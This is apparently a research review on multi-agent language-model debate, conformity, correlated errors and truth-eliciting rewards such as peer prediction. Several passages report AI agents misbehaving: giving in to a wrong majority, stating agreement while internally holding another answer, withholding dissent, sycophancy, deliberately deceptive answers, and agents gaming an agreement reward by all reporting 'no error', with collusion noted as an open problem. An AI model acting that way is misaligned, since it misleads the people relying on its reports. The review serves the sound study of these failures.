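Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. On average, three of the five answers are right, which brings the counts to 6 and 4 and leaves the chance at 60%. In a particular group, four right answers would raise each agent's chance to 70%, and two would lower it to 50%, but these changes cancel out across many groups. The chance of a correct answer is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value.

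Voting helps these agents. The majority is right 68% of the time if they vote on their first answers and 67% of the time if they vote after one round of discussion. The discussion makes their errors more alike, because all five agents adjust to the same set of answers, so voting corrects fewer errors.

The theorem formally requires that an agent's belief in the right answer equal the average belief of the agents it can see. Its most important assumption, though, is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a wrong answer has as much influence as a right one. Suppose instead that agents recognise correct arguments often enough for each right answer to count twice as much as a wrong one. An agent's average chance of being right then rises from 60% to 68% in one round, and a vote after that round is right 79% of the time. Discussion can therefore still be useful under the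 theorem, but it needs something that favours true answers over false ones.

Choi and colleagues confirmed this with a version in which agents stopped changing their answers once they were right. This raised the Qwen groups' average after five rounds to about 83%, but the method requires an answer key. Using the majority's answer in place of the key worked better than ordinary discussion, but the averages were still slightly below those of an immediate vote.

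### Echo chambers

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) models agents that respond to the content of messages. Each agent considers several ideas that could underlie the question. It multiplies the weight of each idea by how likely each message would be if that idea were right.

For example, suppose the question alone makes the truth ten times as plausible as a common misconception, but each message repeating the misconception doubles its weight relative to the truth. The truth is still ahead by 10 to 8 after three such messages, but the misconception leads by 16 to 10 after four, and with enough repetition the question hardly affects which is favored.

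Estornell and Liu prove that in a group of identical models, the chance that another round of discussion changes the leading idea approaches zero as the group grows. Accuracy also falls as more agents share a misconception. These results depend on agents treating every repetition of an idea as new evidence. Copies of one model may share a mistake, so an agent that gave less weight to their agreement would be harder to mislead.

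Estornell and Liu controlled how many of eleven messages gave a particular answer, and models became more likely to repeat that answer as the number rose. The models seemed to give agreement too much weight. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) predicts that a group shifts abruptly to a shared bias once conformity passes a threshold, which depends on the agents' initial bias and how random their replies are. The majority force has a similar effect on arbitrary choices.

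Estornell and Liu also report some of the best results for discussion. A single GPT-3.5 agent solved 53% of a set of arithmetic problems, while six copies that discussed the problems for up to ten rounds solved 88%. Most other gains were a few percentage points. But Estornell and Liu compared these groups with a single agent, so voting alone might have produced much of the improvement, as it did in Choi and colleagues' arithmetic test.

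Between rounds, they also kept only a varied and relevant selection of the messages and had a model correct errors in those. GPT-3.5 groups then reached 93% on arithmetic. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, their scores rose from 63% with ordinary discussion to 69%.

### Why agents change their answers

When an agent changes its answer during a discussion, the others may have persuaded it, it may be following them, or it may just give different answers at different times. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions and examined 1,040 on which the agents disagreed.

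Each agent then answered each disputed question again in three separate runs, starting each time from its original answer. In one run it reconsidered alone, in another it saw the other agents' answers, and in the third it also saw their reasoning. Five agents and 1,040 questions made 5,200 cases. The table counts each case once, under the least information that led the agent to change its answer.

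| What was enough to change the answer | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing others' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasoning too | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

In 37% of cases, the agent changed its answer without hearing from anyone. On the same benchmark, the rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. Counting every change as conformity would therefore greatly exaggerate the influence of other agents.

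In 29% of the cases where the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone, it switched to another agent's answer after seeing the answers without reasons. Hao and colleagues call this "strict conformity", but the term may be too strong, because the adopted answer didn't have to be the majority's and the agent might have recognised a right answer it had overlooked.

The changes in the last row come closest to persuasion by argument. They led to slightly more new errors than corrections, although the difference could be chance. Other tests suggest these models often fail to recognise a bad argument. In cases that Hao and colleagues chose because agents seemed easy to mislead, GPT-4o adopted another agent's wrong answer 64% of the time when it came without an explanation and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible but false one. The corresponding figures were 20% and 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash,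 and 23% and 54% for Qwen3-Plus.

However, the agents did favour right answers somewhat. Hao and colleagues compared agents whose first answers had similar support from the rest of the group. When agents saw only the others' answers, those that were wrong switched to an available right answer 33% of the time, while those that were right switched to a wrong one 24% of the time. When they also saw the others' reasoning, the figures were 40% and 32%. Choi and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of advantage for the truth.

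Discussion had limited effect because the right answer was often missing. Among agents that started out wrong and stayed wrong when reconsidering alone, 49% had no other agent with the right answer in their group, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of four other agents gave the right answer. The agent reading those answers was right 6% of the time when none of the four were right, 14% when one was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were.

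On the disputed questions, individual accuracy rose from 37% to 42% when agents reconsidered alone and to 46% when they also read each other's reasoning. But across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time after either procedure. Compared with reconsidering alone, sharing reasoning corrected 107 group answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens.

When Hao and colleagues told the agents most likely to adopt another's answer to think independently, both good and bad changes of answer became less common, and accuracy didn't detectably improve.

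### Agreement without acceptance

An agent may also state the majority's answer while its internal processing still indicates a different one. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked for this with two-step questions. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, the model must identify Spain and then Madrid.

The agent first answered such a question alone. Three scripted agents then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. Since nobody had mentioned Spain, a trace of Spain inside the model would suggest that it was still working out the premise of its original answer.

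Ni and Zou searched for such traces with the Jacobian lens, which uses activity in a model's intermediate layers to rank the tokens the model is inclined to produce. For agents that had given in, they measured how much more often the original premise ranked in the top 100 than an unrelated place did. They repeated the test with each agent's first answer hidden from it.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Extra traces, visible | Extra traces, hidden |
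|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 85 points | 43 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 22 points | 29 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 24 points | 37 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 3 points | 25 points |

The agents that gave in therefore often still represented their original premise. In Qwen3.5-4B, this premise could still affect the answer. When Ni and Zou pushed the model's internal activity towards the premise, the original answer came back in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they pushed it towards an unrelated place. The effect was smaller and less certain in Qwen3.6-27B and absent in the other two models.

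A model that represents a premise doesn't necessarily believe it. It may work out "Spain" automatically whenever it reads the question, even if it has accepted the others' answer. The traces were also only of the premise. Ni and Zou had first tried to read the answer directly, but their method failed even when they ordered an agent to state an answer other than its own.

These findings suggest that a unanimous group may agree less than it appears to, but they don't provide a better way to vote. When copies of each model discussed questions freely, counting the answers the lens picked out was no more accurate after one round than counting the copies' stated answers. The main test also used only facts the models already knew, which were 3 to 9% of those in the dataset.

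### When each agent holds part of the evidence

Discussion has a clearer advantage when agents know different things. Suppose three agents must choose between suppliers A and B. All three know the same two points in favour of A, and each also knows a different point in favour of B. Without discussion, each agent knows two points for A and one for B, so all three vote for A. If they share what they know, B has three points to A's two. No method of counting the original votes could have selected B, because nobody voted for it.

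Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such tasks to study what happens when agents keep their disagreement to themselves. It starts with a model of a group in which nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents have the right answer. An agent that disagrees with the majority has probability *c* of stating the majority's answer instead of its own. If it does so, it has probability *a* of also adopting that answer privately.

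If the agent speaks up, it and those who disagree with it may reconsider. Let γ be the net rate at which this moves agents towards the right answer. Each round then multiplies the number of agents with the right answer by

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ

This number is greater than 1, so the minority grows, when *c* is below the critical rate

*c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*)

If *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the critical withholding rate is about 0.55. At a withholding rate of 0.4, the minority grows by 16% per round, but at 0.7 it shrinks by 17%. The model assumes that agents who reconsider move towards the truth more often than away from it. If they don't, γ is zero or negative, and speaking up can't bring the group to the truth.

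To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues ran groups of nine different models in 2026. They compared the answers agents gave the group with their answers to a separate question, asked with a promise that no one would see the reply. These private answers may not be real beliefs either. The researchers told some groups to answer honestly, told others to value cohesion, and gave the rest neither instruction.

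Groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate rose above their own critical rate. Asking agents for honesty reduced withholding, while asking for cohesion increased it. The pattern also appeared on HiddenBench, another hidden-profile test, and on a medical one, but it was unclear on a test where agents had to combine paragraphs of text. On that test, agents who reconsidered moved away from the right answer more often than towards it.

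The largest gains came on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out one option. An agent with such a clue has a good reason to disagree, and the others can see why. Gains were small on the medical test, where most private clues were neutral and even the crucial one was weak compared with the shared facts.

When the researchers made agents always withhold disagreement, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. Making agents always voice it helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private. Models that reason at length before answering withheld less disagreement, but they often adopted the majority's answer privately too. They also tended to share only the clues that supported their own choice, and they gained more from discussion with their reasoning switched off.

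Groups recovered from a wrong majority more often than the model predicted, and the recoveries came when agents revealed the hidden clues. The model tracks only answers, so it doesn't account for this benefit of discussion. An agent that learns a new fact can improve its answer even if it isn't especially good at judging arguments.

### Different models, anonymity and independent first answers

*Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* (2025) points out that most studies finding a benefit from discussion used copies of one model. Different models might make different mistakes and so correct one another. Mansuri and colleagues cite ReConcile, a 2024 protocol for discussion among different models, as a case where discussion helped.

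Estornell and Liu got less encouraging results from mixing models. They formed three groups, each with three copies of one model and three of another, and gave each group four tests. In all twelve cases, ordinary discussion produced worse results in the mixed group than in a group of six copies of the better model. On arithmetic, for example, GPT-3.5 with Llama-3 got 76%, while six copies of GPT-3.5 got 88%. Mixing models can bring in a weaker model's errors along with any new ideas.

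Giving copies of one model different roles had mixed effects in Choi and colleagues' study. A team including a "doctor" and a "psychologist" got 84% of medical questions right after two rounds of discussion, and 82% when it voted immediately. A similar team for school mathematics got 80% right after discussion and 94% when it voted immediately.

Anonymity could stop agents from deferring to a particular colleague, but it doesn't hide how many agents hold each view. The agents choosing between the letters k and z saw only random names and still followed the majority. Ni and Zou tested a different measure, hiding an agent's own first answer from it. Three of the four models then gave in more often, though Llama gave in less.

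The evidence for independent first answers is better. They let agents vote before they influence one another, which was the most accurate procedure on average in Choi and colleagues' main comparison. Answering independently first may also help agents resist pressure. In Ni and Zou's study, Qwen3.6-27B gave in 77% of the time when it heard the other agents before answering, compared with 39% when it had already answered and could see its answer. Gemma and the smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern, but Llama again showed the opposite.

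### When a minority should overrule the vote

Sometimes an agent still holds the right answer after the discussion but is outvoted. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The three models answered 1,754 questions independently, discussed them for two rounds and then voted.

The agents ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these, or about one in four. Always siding with the lone agent would therefore have been much worse than following the majority, but a perfect way of choosing between the two sides would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

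If exactly one side is right, overruling the majority improves expected accuracy only when the minority is more likely than not to be right. He and colleagues trained a small statistical classifier to estimate that likelihood from 22 features of the discussion. These included how often other agents had endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the minority had kept its position, and whether it had brought in new arguments. They also tested GPT-4o as a judge that read the whole discussion and chose a side.

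| Method | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

He and colleagues attribute the judge's failure to blind spots it shares with the debating models. The classifier avoided this failure partly by intervening much less often. Eight of its features came from GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments, but it still gained 1.4 points without them.

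The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues chose the classifier's confidence threshold separately for each of six benchmarks, using the same predictions they used to measure the gain. With one threshold for all six, the largest gain was 1.1 points. The method also needs training questions with known answers.

It worked best on school mathematics, where it was right all eleven times it overruled the majority. On common-sense questions, it was right three times out of five, although the minority was right in nearly half of the splits. In mathematics, a lone agent can point to the line where the others' calculation goes wrong. Common-sense questions often have several plausible answers, so the way agents argue reveals less about who is right.

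## Telling truth apart from agreement

How much a majority's answer is worth depends on why its members agree. The usual starting point is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers and an odd number *n* of voters. Each voter is right with probability *p*, and the voters' errors are independent. The majority is then right with a probability equal to the sum of

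C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*.

If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. That is the 44.1% chance that exactly two are right plus the 34.3% chance that all three are. With nine such agents, the majority is right 90% of the time, and this chance approaches 100% as the group grows. If each agent is right less than half the time, the chance of a correct majority approaches zero as the group grows.

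Three copies that make exactly the same errors are still right only 70% of the time, because they always vote the same way and add nothing to one copy's answer. A unanimous vote looks the same from either group, but if both answers were equally likely beforehand, it is right 93% of the time when it comes from the independent agents and only 70% of the time when it comes from the copies.

Most groups lie somewhere between these extremes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses agents whose errors depend partly on something they share and partly on something of their own. If ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine two agents' errors, a very large group's majority is right with probability

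Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* at 0.7 and ρ at 0.4, this is just under 80%, so a huge crowd of these agents does little better than three independent ones.

### How far models share their errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer:

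| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Part of this overlap may have harmless causes. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models that reason independently would still match more often than models that choose at random. And where the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on a correct answer that the study counts as an error.

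The measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question, which matters just as much for a vote. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes this by calculating the share of answer pairs with at least one error in which both answers are wrong and identical.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translated such correlations into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

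*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when judging whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. That makes them worth 2.2 judges, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could bring the total above 2.6. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from how much the vote share varies.

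A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had made errors independently at the same rates, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of these, whereas independent judges would have been right on 99.99% of the items they all agreed on.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was also less accurate than the best single model (84.3% versus 90.5%). At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper cites as evidence that the models collectively know the answers. That conclusion seems too strong, because at least one of 15 agents guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

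Comparing a vote with the best model is a harsh test, because someone has to know beforehand which model is best. Choi and colleagues found that voting did better than an average agent. A single model can also make different errors when it is given different input. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to classify speakers at council meetings by three methods, each with different input. Between 24 and 30% of each method's errors were not shared by the other two, and the majority vote was more accurate than any single method.

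The number of possible answers also matters, because a larger range gives wrong answers more room to scatter. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used the consensus of several models to choose among 12 solutions to each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The chosen solution was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the solver's own most common answer. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) examined problems on which a model's most common answer was wrong. That answer made up 20 to 63% of the wrong responses on AIME, compared with 65 to 87% on an easier mathematics test.

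A single model can also agree with itself and be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On science questions with four options, the largest model often gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. Consistency was a better guide to correctness for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and for both models it was a better guide on AIME math problems than on the science questions.

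### Why paying for agreement doesn't buy truth

Developers without an answer key might reward agents for giving matching reports. Suppose 10% of files contain an error, and two agents check each file independently. Each check is right 70% of the time, and an agent earns 1 point if its report matches its partner's.

Two agents match 58% of the time if they report what they find, but every time if they both always report "no error". Neither gains by changing its strategy alone, so always reporting "no error" is an equilibrium, and it earns a higher reward than honest reporting. It would work just as well for both to always report an error.

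Honesty isn't an equilibrium in this example. When an agent finds an error, its partner has only a 38% chance of finding one too, because most files are fine and the first finding may be a mistake. The agent therefore does better by reporting "no error". *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) warns that training methods based on mutual agreement can likewise lead models to reinforce one another's false answers.

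Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser offered a remedy in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Their method, peer prediction, rewards a report for how well it predicts another agent's report. With the files, it could work as follows:

1. The designer calculates how likely the partner is to report an error. This is 38% if the agent's own check found an error and 32% if it didn't.
2. The agent reports what it found, and the designer converts the report into the matching forecast.
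3. The designer scores the forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the partner's actual report. Under this rule, an agent expects its best score when the forecast equals its real belief.

An agent that finds an error believes the 38% forecast, so it expects to score best by reporting the error, even though its partner will probably report none. Honest reporting is now an equilibrium, although nobody ever learns which files had errors.

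*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that the result holds only if the agents start from the same probabilities and what one agent observes carries information about what another observes. Honesty is also only one of several equilibria. If both agents always report "no error", each scores −0.38 on average, which is better than the −0.64 that honest agents score.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

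Peer prediction in this form needs a designer who knows the probabilities. Drazen Prelec removed that requirement in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) by asking each respondent for an answer and an estimate of what share of the others will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares, so the score is positive when the answer is more common than people predicted. Respondents also get points for accurate predictions.

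Honesty is an equilibrium because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who holds a view expects it to be more common than people without it would predict, and so expects to score best by reporting it. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same probabilities and draw the right conclusions from their own opinions.

Prelec and colleagues later used the same idea to choose between answers. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) describes their rule, which selects the answer that is more popular than people predict. *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) points out that this may be a minority answer.

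Suppose 100 people answer the question "Does sugar make children restless?" The 65 who say yes expect 90% of people to agree with them. The 35 who say no know that the belief is a common mistake, so they expect 80% to say yes.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Truth serum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 86.5% | −0.28 |
| No | 35% | 13.5% | +1.01 |

"No" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. The rule works here because the informed minority can predict the majority's mistake, while the majority hardly knows that the minority exists.

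The surprisingly popular method can also fail. If 8% of people believe a conspiracy theory and everyone expects 3% to believe it, the method selects the theory as correct because it is more popular than expected. Prelec's assumptions exclude this case, but real groups may not meet them.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth serum as a training reward against sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It cites Prelec on two cases where honesty loses its advantage, when everyone already knows how common each answer is and when people give the same answer for different reasons. It also describes a training group that had settled on one answer but still predicted a mix of answers. If every agent says yes but predicts that only 80% will say yes, each receives a reward of about 0.22, whether or not yes is true.

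Even when these methods work, they reward an agent for reporting what it believes, even if the belief is false. An agent that honestly believes in the sugar effect is still wrong, like the judge in the cake-sale debate.

### Tests on language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models. A small "expert" model estimates the probability of one agent's answer before and after reading a second agent's answer. The second agent's reward is the increase in log probability. Agents get no reward for all giving the same fixed answer, because an expert that already predicts "yes" from every agent can't improve its prediction by reading one of their answers. If all the agents and experts share the same starting probabilities, no other equilibrium gives agents a higher reward than honesty.

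To test the method, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

Only one of the four answering agents had instructions to deceive, so the honest agents could usually predict one another's answers. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. A mistake that most agents share and the expert doesn't foresee could be just as hard to deal with, since those agents could also predict one another's answers.

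Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule and four other ways of combining answers. They asked each of five open models every question 25 times, for 125 votes per question. No method consistently beat a single answer across questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. On the expert questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The expert questions came from a small part of Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers had screened out questions that leading models could answer, so shared errors were especially likely. The models seldom included a minority that both knew the truth and foresaw the majority's mistake.

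An earlier test was more encouraging. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) adapted the principle to the answers of a single model (GPT-2 or LLaMA-2) and improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 24 percentage points. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, where discounting the expected answer should help most.

### Who decides what counts as evidence

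All these experiments need an answer key, which can also be based on agreement. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Agents can also pass on ways of interpreting evidence along with their conclusions. In the model in *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026), agents learn less well when they share interpretations than when they share beliefs alone, if one hypothesis is true and the agents have seen different data.

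Epistemic norms are a community's shared standards for what counts as evidence or justification. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that these norms are as culturally contingent as any others. One community may trust repeatable experiments, while another trusts sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would arrive at one correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They decline to assume this for any kind of question, including factual ones.

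The argument draws on research showing that people depend on inherited practices without understanding why they work. An important rule and a silly one can look alike to people inside a culture, because breaking either brings the same punishment. This is a good reason to be modest about one's own standards, but the argument also assumes that some rules really are important, even if no one can tell which.

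The opposing view is that proof, prediction and experiment limit which epistemic norms can last. Charles Peirce, a founder of pragmatism, argued in 1877 that inquiry needs a method that settles opinions by something those opinions can't affect. Suppose one group of agents accepts whatever order count its senior agent gives, while another recounts the file. If the senior agent says 415 and the file holds 412, the first group will expect three parcels that never arrive. It can blame the warehouse once or twice, but as the errors repeat, anyone who relies on its counts has more reason to switch to recounting.

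The best reply is that someone has to decide whether the missing parcels count against the senior agent or the warehouse, and epistemic norms govern that decision. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) accepts that successful predictions can reinforce such norms, particularly in societies that have come to rely on feedback from the physical world, but it treats this reliance as another product of culture. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that we should judge theories by their usefulness, not by whether they correspond to reality.

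Defenders of outside checks can answer that a group's agreement doesn't make a belief useful either. A count of 415 won't help anyone pack 412 parcels, however many agents endorse it. Leibo and colleagues came close to accepting this in an online discussion of their essay. When a commenter objected that fetal alcohol syndrome affects people's temper whatever their society's norms, the researchers granted that the effect was true "in the sense that you can measure it" and that knowing about it helps in treating patients.

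The two sides therefore disagree less about the parcels than it first appears. Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes" and regard convergence as an empirical question. They also distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those between incompatible values. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), their longer account, describes epistemic norms as inventions but also as the foundation of science.

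Outside checks are strong where results come back quickly and someone has to act on them. They are weaker where several standards pass the same checks or where an answer takes decades, and they can't be used to choose a principle of fairness.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) offers a middle position, in which an epistemic norm is legitimate if the community of inquirers could not reasonably reject it. Copies of one model that share a blind spot might never notice a good reason to reject a norm, so the community would have to include other inquirers.

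### Testing what a group's agreement depends on

If a question has a known answer, a tester can have most of the agents give the same wrong answer, as Ni and Zou did with scripted agents. With the order file, the majority would report 415, and the tester would record whether the remaining agent recounts and gives the correct answer, 412. An agent that never changes its answer would also pass, so other trials need a majority that is right and an agent that starts out wrong.

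*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied how many agents in a group of three had seen misinformation. On factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B groups were right 50% of the time with one exposed agent and 40% with three. A prompt encouraging scepticism made no detectable difference to the Llama groups, but it raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120B groups with one exposed agent from 45% to 53%. Such tests measure resistance to pressure on checkable questions, and an agent that can check its answer by recounting a file may still give way on a question it cannot check.

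Swapping arbitrary labels tests whether agents agree on an answer or only on its name or position. If option A is 412 and option B is 415, exchanging the letters should not change which number the agents choose. Ding shuffled the options and found that part of the models' apparent confidence came from an answer's position. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues removed the content altogether by showing models random strings of characters and making them choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs still agreed more than chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But agreement that survives a swap isn't necessarily correct, because a shared misconception will survive it too.

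Comparing private and public answers, as Mansuri and colleagues did, can reveal agents that go along with a group while answering differently in private, but not an error that they all make even when answering alone. Ten copies that miscount the orders in the same way will answer 415 in both settings, and that match could make them look more trustworthy than they are.

A tester can also add outside evidence late. After the agents have settled on 415, one of them receives the warehouse's record of 412 parcels. If the group changes its answer, this may show that it can still correct an agreed answer, or only that the agents follow the latest message, as the smaller Qwen model often did with labels. To distinguish the two, other runs should introduce an irrelevant or clearly unreliable record at the same point. A comparison with runs in which the agents have the warehouse's record from the start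 would show how much the earlier agreement keeps them from accepting it. The test requires evidence that the tester already has good reason to trust, so it can't settle questions for which nobody has such evidence.
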